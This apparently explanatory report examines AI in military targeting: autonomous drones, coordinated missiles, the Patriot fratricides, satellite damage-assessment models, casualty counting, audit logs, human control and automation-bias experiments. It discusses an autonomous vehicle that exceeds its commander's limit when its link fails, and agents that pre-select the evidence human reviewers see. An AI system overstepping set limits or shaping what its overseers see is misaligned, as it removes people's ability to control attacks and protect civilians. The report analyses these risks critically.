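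*AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported three days before the strike that these drones might evade conventional detectors. According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Beskrestnov had also described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and warned that "a drone detector no longer saves you". Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, so a drone without a radio link also leaves people on the ground less time to take cover.

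Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. These Ukrainian tests seem to conflict with the ban that officials described in June, unless the ban exempts tests or the government has since relaxed it. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean attacks.

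### Missiles that share out targets

A drone without a link receives no report that another drone has already hit its target. Orchestrike, a system from the European missile maker MBDA, instead connects missiles to one another and to their operator during flight. Thompson, writing for the trade outlet Airforce Technology, reports that MBDA presented it at the Paris Air Show in 2023 and at Farnborough in 2024, with Spear cruise missiles that attack targets in an order of priority set by the operator. MBDA says the system will improve survival against threats and overall performance while keeping a human in the loop. Thompson gives no results from live firings, and the air show presentations do not show how the system would perform against an enemy that shoots back.

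The principle is the assignment problem from planning, recalculated in flight. Take two missiles, one sent to the radar and one to a fuel depot, each with a 70 per cent chance of surviving the enemy's defences and a certain hit if it does. Without coordination, each target has a 70 per cent chance of being hit. If the missiles can swap targets, a lone survivor always goes to the radar:

chance of hitting the radar = 1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent

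chance of hitting the depot = 0.7² = 49 per cent

The expected number of hits is 1.4 in both cases. In this example, coordination moves damage towards the target the operator ranked first without increasing the total. It could increase the total if the missiles also shared warnings and avoided more of the defences.

Even with a human in the loop, the operator may have approved both targets and their order but not the particular missile that hits the radar. Civilian harm depends partly on the direction of approach, so the staff would need to estimate it for every approach the software might choose, or forbid some approaches. Thompson does not explain what the missiles would do if jamming cut their links to the operator but not to each other.

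### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Armed forces have much longer experience with automation in air defence. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. It received no reply to its check for a friendly identification signal, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile.

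The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the criteria for identifying an anti-radar missile were too broad, because they covered many such missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The software may have applied its rule as written. Limiting a weapon to one type of target therefore protects other objects only if the definition of that type excludes them.

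A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also said that with about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights, the radars had millions of opportunities to misread a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, and image recognition has the same difficulty when targets are rare.

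These cases complicate the common argument that autonomy is safe where there is little clutter. The Tornado had few objects around it in the sky, but its flight path resembled a missile's and its identification signal did not get through. Ramos (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but rejects them for close combat on the ground. He calls the sky predictable and says objects there are straightforward to tell apart.

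Ramos bases his case for human judgement on his own mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his Ranger platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same thing, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. His experience is better evidence for that kind of assistance than for relying on a person to decide alone. He could, however, take responsibility at once and say what had misled him.

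### Limits set before launch

When nobody can stop a weapon after launch, a commander can still restrict where and for how long it searches, what it searches for, and how many times it may attack. Suppose a drone searching for a radar among civilian vehicles detects the radar 70 per cent of the time and mistakes 0.2 per cent of the civilian vehicles for it.

**Area** makes the largest difference in this example. A search of ten square kilometres containing 2,000 civilian vehicles would produce four false detections on average, and only about 15 per cent of detections would be the radar (0.7 ÷ 4.7). A search of a tenth of a square kilometre around the radar's last known position, containing 20 civilian vehicles, would raise that share to about 95 per cent (0.7 ÷ 0.74). But if the radar has moved out of the smaller area, every detection is false. A smaller area also makes it easier to estimate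 civilian harm in advance, because the staff must consider fewer places where the weapon might explode.

A time limit reduces the number of new vehicles that enter the small area. If 500 vehicles an hour drive through it, the software will produce another false target about once an hour, or an average of 0.17 in ten minutes. A short limit also stops the drone from acting on an old decision. The commander may have known that the road was empty at noon, but it may not be empty after the school day ends.

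**Target type** works best as a limit when the objects have no civilian use, such as missile launchers. A limit to "lorries" would protect very little. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have been limited to propane tanks alone, but these are normally civilian objects. In the test that Kokhanovskyy described, the type was whatever the software could recognise, so nearly all the protection had to come from the limit on area.

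A cap on the number of attacks limits the total damage but does not make any single attack more accurate. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks can do so only once, so ten of them can directly cause at most ten explosions, although a drone that explodes beside a fuel tank could set off a much larger blast. A lower cap for the whole group requires communication. Without it, all ten drones can attack the same lorry, because the other nine cannot be called off after the first succeeds.

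These limits also depend on the weapon measuring its position correctly. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the radio link, so a drone might search the wrong square kilometre while its software places it inside the permitted one. A drone can also find its position using stored pictures of the terrain, like those investigators found on the Russian module, but this method fails if snow or bombing has since changed the ground.

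## Assessing damage after a strike

When a weapon attacks without a video link, somebody has to inspect the site later to learn what it hit, as Ukrainian drone pilots reportedly did after the test near Bakhmut. Armed forces call the organised version of this work battle damage assessment. Staff use the result to decide whether to attack again or close the target, and developers may also use it to train the next recognition model.

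### Three questions about one radar

For the radar at the edge of the town, the three levels of assessment cover whether the missile damaged the trailer or its antenna, whether the radar can still guide missiles, and whether the network around it can still threaten aircraft.

Photographs are most useful for judging physical damage, such as a broken antenna or a burnt trailer. They are much weaker evidence of whether equipment still works. A radar with a dented panel may still operate, while one that looks untouched may have lost its power supply or its crew. Listening for its signals is a better test, although a silent radar may only be switched off. The state of the network matters most to a commander who wants two days of safe flying, and to judge it the staff has to watch the neighbouring radars as well, possibly for days.

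Civilian research has the same gap between visible damage and its consequences. The model in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) labels a patch of farmland "bombed" if it contains at least one crater of any size. It cannot determine whether the field is safe to enter.

### Comparing images from before and after

Damage-assessment software usually compares satellite images of a place from before and after the strike. It takes each building's outline from the earlier image, since the strike may have destroyed the outline in the later one, and lays it over both. In a common design, one neural network converts each view of the building into a list of numbers, and the software subtracts one list from the other. It then uses the difference and the list for the later view to calculate a probability for each grade of damage,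 and assigns the building the most probable grade. Other models grade every pixel and average the results within the outline.

Much of this research relies on *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), a dataset built for disaster relief. Some of the researchers who built it worked for the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency helped to obtain some of the images. The dataset covers 19 natural disasters and no wars. Annotators gave each building one of four grades: no damage, minor damage such as missing pieces of roof, major damage such as a partly collapsed wall, or destroyed. Experts who reviewed random samples found that 2 to 3 per cent of the labels were wrong. The 850,736 annotations appear to count every building twice, once in the image taken before the disaster and once in the image taken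 after it, because the damage labels add up to exactly half that number.

About three-quarters of the graded buildings were undamaged, which makes overall accuracy a poor measure. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When their first model labelled a building "major damage", it was right 73 per cent of the time, but it found fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage. Its F1 score for that grade was 0.009, and its average across the four grades was 0.32. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports averages between 0.79 and 0.82 for nine models tested on the same dataset.

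That is a large improvement, but the test is easier than assessing damage in a new war would be. The test images come from the same disasters as the training images, as Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan (2024) note in *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*. Each building also gets a single damage grade, even if only part of it is damaged. A military planner may need to know whether a missile hit one particular hall of a factory, which a grade for the whole building would not show.

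### One damaged building in an intact street

Earthquakes and hurricanes tend to damage whole districts, so a model can score well at assessing damage to one building by relying on the condition of the buildings around it. This shortcut fails after a precision strike, which is meant to damage one building and spare its neighbours.

Guo and colleagues tested for the shortcut by digitally moving buildings. They took 500 damaged buildings whose neighbours had the same grade of damage and pasted them onto empty ground among intact buildings in other images. They also moved 500 intact buildings into badly damaged areas. The buildings' pixels stayed the same, so any change in the model's answer had to come from the surroundings.

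The researchers then built an add-on that leaves the existing model unchanged and combines its probabilities with those of two extra networks. One network takes in almost nothing but the building. The other takes in the surroundings, but the researchers often swapped these for different surroundings in its training images so that it would rely on them less.

| Test | Existing models | With the add-on |
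|---|---|---|
| Real damaged buildings among mostly intact ones: share detected | 50–68% | 59–66% |
| Damaged buildings moved among intact ones: share still called damaged | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Intact buildings moved among badly damaged ones: share called damaged | 73–87% | 27–44% |
| Destroyed buildings in a town new to the models: share recognised as destroyed | 1–32% | 32–42% |

The last row comes from İslahiye, a Turkish town that an earthquake struck in 2023. In İslahiye, 43 per cent of the damaged buildings stood among mostly intact ones, compared with 10 per cent in the xBD disasters other than floods. Three of the models averaged F1 scores of only 0.35 to 0.48 there, even though the researchers had cut the number of grades from four to three. The add-on helped in both directions but still missed more than half of the destroyed buildings.

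Researchers had earlier tried to solve the problem by retraining a model on scenes with a single damaged building pasted in. The retrained model found 88 per cent of the pasted buildings in new scenes of that kind, but it did no better overall than before on real buildings that differed from their neighbours.

None of these tests used war damage, although Guo and colleagues say that damage in war is usually isolated. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) introduces a dataset made for a conflict, with six categories of damage and construction, and claims strong performance on it. A good result in Gaza would not show how well the same model performs on Iranian air bases. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the whole field still has difficulty with new events and regions. It also reports that human experts still produce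 most rapid damage maps after disasters by eye, which suggests that high benchmark scores have not yet persuaded the people who need the maps.

### Smoke, viewing angle and closed roofs

Smoke and haze can hide a target when staff most want to see it. A different viewing angle can make an intact building appear to have changed. If a satellite photographs a 20-metre-high building from 25 degrees off vertical, the roof appears about 9 metres from its true position. A second photograph from the same angle on the opposite side shifts it the other way, so the roof seems to have moved almost 19 metres. Gupta and colleagues corrected for average shifts across each disaster, but a single correction for a whole scene cannot be accurate for both tall and low buildings. Changes in the weather can also cause a model to misclassify buildings. On the snowy outskirts of İslahiye, one model classified 11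 of 38 intact buildings as damaged, and the add-on reduced that to two.

Damage inside a building is harder to assess because it may leave almost no trace in an overhead image. A bomb that passes through a roof before exploding can wreck a command post and leave a hole one metre wide. In an image where each pixel covers half a metre, that hole fills about four pixels. Gupta and colleagues note that satellite images rarely show the condition of walls and windows. An analyst may therefore need a view from the side, or evidence that the people inside have stopped transmitting.

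Some satellites carry radar, which sends microwaves to the ground and records the echoes, so they can produce images at night and through cloud and smoke. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, trained a model on long series of these images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites. The model estimates the probability that each building is damaged, and users choose how high that probability must be for the map to mark the building. An aid agency deciding where to send surveyors can accept more doubtful cases than an air force should before sending crews past a radar it has attacked.

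A single damaged building is still hard to detect in radar images. *BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) pairs photographs taken before disasters with radar images taken after them. Guo and colleagues tested five models on this dataset. The models correctly graded about 97 per cent of buildings whose neighbours were in the same state, but they detected only 8 to 12 per cent of damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones, and the add-on did not improve that. A model could therefore easily call a damaged building intact if it used a radar image taken through the smoke after a precise strike.

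### Attack again or close the target

The consequences of a wrong damage assessment depend on the direction of the error. If analysts conclude that a destroyed radar still works, the force wastes another missile on it and puts the houses beside it at risk again. If they conclude that a working radar is destroyed, the staff takes it off the target list and aircraft fly within its range.

In a hypothetical campaign, a force fires one missile at each of 100 radars and disables 60. The damage assessment correctly labels 60 per cent of the disabled radars "destroyed", but it also gives that label to 10 per cent of the working ones.

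| Actual state | Labelled "destroyed" | Labelled "still working" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 out of action | 36 | 24 |
| 40 working | 4 | 36 |

The staff orders second strikes on 60 radars, 24 of them needlessly, and wrongly treats as destroyed four radars that can still guide missiles. If it accepted weaker evidence of destruction, the assessment might recognise 80 per cent of the radars that were out of action but mislabel 30 per cent of the working ones. Needless strikes would then fall to 12, and the number of working radars overlooked would rise to 12. A commander short of missiles might prefer the second setting, and a pilot would probably prefer the first.

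Some damage scales include a grade of "possibly damaged". Cioppa and colleagues argue that this describes the analyst's uncertainty, not the building's condition, and cite a suggestion to count such buildings as intact. That may be reasonable for a research dataset, but in a targeting system it would make uncertainty about the damage a reason to attack again. A separate "unknown" label would let the staff look again before attacking. Maven can reportedly turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes, so a second attack could go ahead before better evidence arrives. The staff would also need a new estimate of civilian harm before a second attack, because rescuers and relatives may have gathered at the site since the first.

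A near miss is especially likely to mislead a model that infers a building's damage from its surroundings. If a missile misses a command post and wrecks the buildings around it, such a model may label the command post damaged. The staff would then record the strike as a success, even though it had harmed the neighbours and left the threat in place.

A correct damage label does not show that the target was the right one. In May 2023, a US strike intended for a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria killed Lufti Hasan Masto, identified as a farmer in ABC News' *US airstrike targeting al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer*. A year later, Central Command concluded that its forces had misidentified the target, as Cunningham (2024) reports in *U.S. Central Command finds 2023 U.S. airstrike in Syria killed civilian*. Neither account mentions AI. Assessors who checked only whether the weapon had killed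 the man the forces fired at would have judged the strike a success, as would assessors at Minab who checked only whether the building had collapsed.

Reusing damage labels as training data can reinforce a model's identification errors. Suppose a force destroys 100 objects that its software labelled "radar", but ten were civilian lorries. The damage assessment correctly records all 100 as destroyed. If developers then add the pictures to the training set as confirmed radars, one in ten of the new examples will train the network to label a lorry as a radar. The next model will probably flag more such lorries, and strikes on them will supply more false examples. To prevent this, someone must establish what each object was, using evidence other than the original label, before its picture enters the training set.

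### Counting the dead

Battle damage assessment concerns the target, so it does not count civilian casualties. A picture of a collapsed roof does not show who was under it or whether they were fighters. Fragments can kill a passer-by without leaving a mark detectable by satellite, and injured people may die in hospital weeks later.

The US military reviews reports of civilian harm separately, and these reviews can be short. Airwars describes a review of a January 2017 strike in Mosul that killed at least 15 civilians through what the military called "unexpected collateral damage". The declassified assessment includes part of a newspaper interview with a survivor but does not recommend a fuller investigation.

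Airwars works from public material, such as local news, photographs and posts by relatives, and sometimes contacts sources directly. It records a minimum and maximum number of civilian deaths for each incident and grades the evidence by the number of credible sources. For a strike in Somalia in October 2022, Airwars (2022) gives a range of 0 to 1 civilian deaths, because local sources disagreed on whether one of the dead was a militant or a civilian.

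Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths caused by the US-led coalition against Islamic State, while the coalition has admitted 1,437 casualties. The coalition has flight records and weapon video that outsiders cannot see, but a review that starts from reports of harm may miss deaths that nobody reported. Airwars can find some of those deaths in local sources, but it often cannot check which aircraft dropped the bomb. Neither total is complete, and the gap of nearly six to one is too large to treat the official figure as a reliable measure of whether targeting has improved.

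### "No way of knowing"

A military that accepts it killed a civilian may still be unable to establish whether AI contributed. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, according to his family. The US Air Force's chief of staff later signed a letter of condolence.

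Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that when journalists asked about AI, a military spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that anyone had used it at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

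Both replies can be true if the investigators found no sign of AI because nobody had recorded its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says none examined the technology behind the choice of target. The investigators' finding is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part. Moore's remark was general, so it is also weak evidence that AI was used in this strike, and the question in Airwars' headline remains open.

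Other facts about the case are also uncertain. According to the investigation, the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty. According to Airwars' archived record of the strike, the military admitted killing two civilians, in a report that did not separate this incident from one in Syria the same day. Most sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one listed him among the dead of an armed group.

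### What an investigator would need

A record of only whether AI was used is too broad to be useful. In al-Qaim, a vision model might have been the first to mark the car in imagery, might have ranked it on a list, or might have had nothing to do with it. An investigator would need to follow the target through each step to find out which.

| Record | What it should contain for the radar strike | What it could reveal |
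|---|---|---|
| Data versions | The images, database entry and no-strike list as they stood that day, with the date of last observation | Whether the information was out of date |
| Model outputs | The model's version, its label and score, the threshold, and any ranking or written summary | Whether the software misidentified the object or hid doubt |
| Human changes | Who accepted, rejected or edited each output, when, and what they had on screen | Whether anyone examined the evidence |
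| Approvals | The person who approved the attack, the information they received and any conditions they set | What the approving officer knew |
| Predicted harm | The expected casualties, the assumed number of residents and the weapon chosen | Whether the estimate was reasonable |
| Results | The damage assessment, later casualty reports and any correction to the database | Whether the staff learned of an error and acted on it |

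Software has to save these records at the time of the decision. During the war in Ukraine, engineers sometimes retrained Maven's models overnight, so running the current model on an old image might not reproduce the box that an analyst saw. Correcting a database entry would also erase the original mistake unless the database kept the earlier version.

When a detection passes through several companies' programs, keeping the records connected is probably harder than storing them. Ten images of five megabytes each for 1,000 targets would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Frank Whitworth, when he directed the NGA, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with it. That label would help an investigator only if it stayed attached when someone copied the product into a target folder or a language model summarised it.

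Outsiders may still be unable to see the records. Central Command said many of its findings about Masto's death were classified. But an internal investigator with the right clearance could at least use a complete log to answer the question about al-Qaim that the spokesperson could not answer.

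## What human review can and cannot catch

A complete log would show that an officer approved the strike on the radar and how long the officer had the file open, but not whether the approval amounted to control over the attack. Campaigners, philosophers and governments disagree about what amounts to control, and an armed force cannot design a good review without taking some position on it.

### What counts as human control

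*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as too subjective and ambiguous to apply.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four common elements of the definitions in circulation: operators have training and clear information about the system; they have a way to intervene and enough time to use it; the weapon behaves predictably; and somebody is accountable for it from design to retirement. The International Committee of the Red Cross puts more weight on limits set in advance. Since 2021 it has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict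 the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. It has also called for humans to supervise those weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start from moral responsibility instead. According to Liu and Xu, the two philosophers adapted an older theory, which holds people responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Applied to a weapon, the theory sets two conditions. The whole system, people and machines together, must respond to human reasons for and against attacking. The outcome must also trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for using it.

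On this account, a person pressing a button is neither sufficient nor always necessary. If a family walks up to the radar trailer, that is a strong reason not to fire. A weapon that reliably detected the family and turned away would respond to that reason even with nobody watching. An officer who approved the attack from yesterday's photograph could not, because the photograph would not show the family. Someone responsible for the weapon would still need to know how often it failed to detect people.

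The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" focuses on the decision to use a weapon rather than on its operation. The word "appropriate" lets the required level vary, and a commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the place, time and type of target. Davidovic (2026) notes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a UN negotiating text of December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Combining judgment and control makes agreement easier, but two governments could accept the phrase and still disagree about whether a 20-second check satisfies it.

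### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as the standard for machines that act by themselves. It is modelled on mission command, the military practice in which a commander states the purpose and the limits and leaves the subordinate to work out how to achieve the purpose. They think control is the wrong standard because continuous control needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and because it loses the speed that made autonomy attractive.

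They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway along it.

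Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as a success, which is probably right for an evacuation, since waiting at the tree could kill the soldier. The same conduct would be much harder to defend in an attack. Suppose a weapon ordered to search one square kilometre lost its link and went beyond the boundary because the commander plainly wanted the radar destroyed. Approval after the explosion would come too late to protect anyone living outside the boundary.

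Commanders let human subordinates judge such exceptions because both share training and a culture and have some experience of each other. Hepworth and colleagues concede that this mutual trust does not apply to machines, and rate shared understanding and the commander's intent as only partly applicable. Their proposal is therefore better suited to tasks where exceeding a limit can do little harm than to choosing whom to attack.

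### When software interprets the evidence

Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, worries more about what happens before anyone approves anything. She writes about agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, uses other software to carry it out, and decides what to do next based on the results.

If a commander tells such an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several lorries, the agent could choose which cameras to consult, send a drone for another look, reconcile conflicting reports of how many vehicles there are, and decide when it has enough evidence to identify the lorry. Older software might refer a detection to a person whenever its score fell below a fixed threshold. An agent might accept a lower score because its stored records show that shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle last time, and it would also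 decide whether to ask a person.

By the time an officer sees the proposed target, software has already selected and interpreted the evidence. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out an alibi recorded on video. We would blame the wrongful charge on the police's omission rather than the prosecutor's signature. She concludes that a human signature at the end of the process would be "window-dressing", and that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage a battle in lethal operations.

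She anticipates the reply that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She answers that an agent breaks its orders into new sub-goals as the situation changes, so neither the designer's intention nor the commander's may explain what it finally proposes. People could monitor the agent while it works, but she thinks the volume of processing would force them to rely on another AI.

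She argues convincingly that a final approval cannot repair a misleading file, but this problem may not be unique to machines. Commanders have always depended on analysts who decide what goes into a file, and the police officer in her analogy is human. However, a commander can question an analyst about an omission and hold the analyst responsible for it. A language model can also produce an explanation, but the explanation may not match how the model reached its result.

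In the analogy, a prosecutor with access to the full police record might have found the alibi, so giving human reviewers more of the underlying information may be a partial remedy. Davidovic herself accepts that human engagement can reduce some risks, such as errors by object-recognition software, where a person can look at the same picture.

She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using agents this way. Two announcements show only what the Pentagon intends to do. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it promised to develop agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that can direct autonomous vehicles from plain-language orders.

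### Testing a review

These accounts put human judgment in different places, but between them they suggest what to ask about any officer who reviews a strike.

| What the reviewer needs | In the radar strike | How a review can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to study the images and ask about the houses | The next target appears before the officer has opened the second image |
| Independent information | A recent picture or report that the software did not select | A summary of the same database entry that produced the nomination |
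| Understanding of the system's errors | Knowing that the model confuses folded cranes with radars, and how often | Knowing only that the score is 0.65 |
| Authority to refuse | Power to reject or postpone the strike without a penalty | The officer must justify every refusal but no approval |
| Ability to stop the attack | A working link to the crew after approval | Approval launches the weapon, and nobody can recall it |

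Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. An officer who has an hour to check an entry may still miss an error if the record is outdated. In the Minab case, several earlier reviews did not correct the mistake.

Software can log how long an officer spends on a review and which sources the officer opens, but the officer's authority to refuse a target is harder to measure. If an officer never refuses a target, the nominations may be excellent or the officer may not dare to object. An inspector could learn more by checking whether a superior reversed each refusal and what happened to the officer afterwards.

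### A thousand approvals in a day

The test of time allows some simple arithmetic. If one reviewer had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, each would get:

1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000 = 1.44 minutes

That is about 86 seconds. With 20 people working continuously, the total for each target rises to:

20 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 person-minutes

Keeping 20 people at work around the clock takes 60 people in eight-hour shifts. Sharing the work gives each of them more time for each target, but a commander who must personally approve every target still has 86 seconds for each. In that time, the commander can decide whether to trust the staff but can seldom check the evidence.

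US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but the calculation does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing them, because staffs may have prepared many of the files beforehand. If they had prepared 900 files, and each needed only a two-minute final check, those checks would take 1,800 of the 20 reviewers' 28,800 person-minutes. The remaining 27,000 would allow four and a half person-hours for each of the other 100 targets. One approval can also cover several targets at the same base.

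Earlier preparation can also make a review look more thorough than it is. Ten hours of study two years ago cannot reveal a family that moved in last week. A more useful figure would be the time someone spent on current evidence for each target, counted separately from the time spent on the original file.

More mistakes also get through review as the number of nominations grows. If 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, four wrong targets remain. At 10,000 nominations with the same error rate, 40 remain. To bring that back to four, reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors. They are more likely to catch a smaller share than before, because the same 20 people would have less than three person-minutes for each target. If their catch rate fell to 50 per cent, 100 wrong targets would remain.

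Reviewers also refuse some correct nominations. If they refuse 10 per cent of the 980 in the smaller case, they turn down 98 good targets along with 16 bad ones. A commander who learned that six refusals in seven were mistaken might press the staff to refuse less often, although the 16 correct refusals would have prevented 16 wrongful attacks.

### Experiments on automation bias

The 80 per cent is an invented figure. Researchers have tried to measure how people respond to a machine's advice, mostly in surveys and simulations with no real stakes.

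For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

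Changing an answer could have been sensible rather than a sign of bias, because the advice was often right and participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options. The study is good evidence that people's background affects how readily they change their minds, but it does not show how often a trained reviewer would approve a wrong target.

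In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were similar in age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

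This is encouraging, but it is hard to say why the cadets did better. They had received some instruction in AI and military decisions, but they also took the survey three years after the public did. They were volunteers from one course who spent about 12 minutes on the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped but do not claim to have proved it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and infer that people distrust good advice more often than they follow bad advice. This result is doubtful. The survey counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and the total seems to include trials where the AI agreed with them. Five easier rounds for 236 cadets, with an AI adviser in four of nine conditions, would give about 524 trials, close to the 516 the study reports. A cadet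 who was already right and kept the answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people from a university and 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

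When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second, which was online. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment after the robot disagreed, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, which is worse than random guessing. The robot had told everyone that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. Participants reversed "civilian" answers less readily than "enemy" answers, which suggests that they took the stakes somewhat seriously. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting.

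The cadets' 8 per cent and the online group's 67 per cent differ partly because the second figure covers only cases of disagreement. The tasks probably matter too. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's online participants had to rely on their memory of a briefly shown picture. People who cannot check an answer have little reason to prefer their own, so giving reviewers independent information seems more important than telling them to be vigilant.

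In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from the results of a scan. Among those who learned that an AI had named a particular person, 35 per cent chose that person, compared with none in the group without the AI. Several who followed the AI said they thought AI did not make mistakes.

Advice can also influence the moral part of a decision. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a command simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war and chose among five options, ranging from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Of the cadets with a robot adviser, 48.8 per cent changed their answer, as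 did 47.6 per cent of those with a human adviser. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

The influence was therefore not unique to machines. No group answered a second time without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. Still, a platform that recommends how much civilian harm to accept could sway an officer even if every fact it displayed were correct.

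### Designing a better review

One common proposal is to show reviewers how uncertain the software is. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still under test. Comparable members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A reassuring label can therefore increase trust without improving decisions. Reviewers need an uncertainty score that engineers have calibrated on similar terrain. A general warning, such as the robot's admission that it could be wrong, is too weak.

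**Judging first** means that reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments did this and many still changed their minds, so recording an answer first is not enough. A staff could also send every disagreement to another person instead of letting the reviewer switch.

Suppose a reviewer is right 72 per cent of the time, the software is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in about 68 per cent of cases, and when they agree they will be right 96 per cent of the time. The staff could spend most of its effort on the remaining 32 per cent. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right if both rely on the same outdated record.

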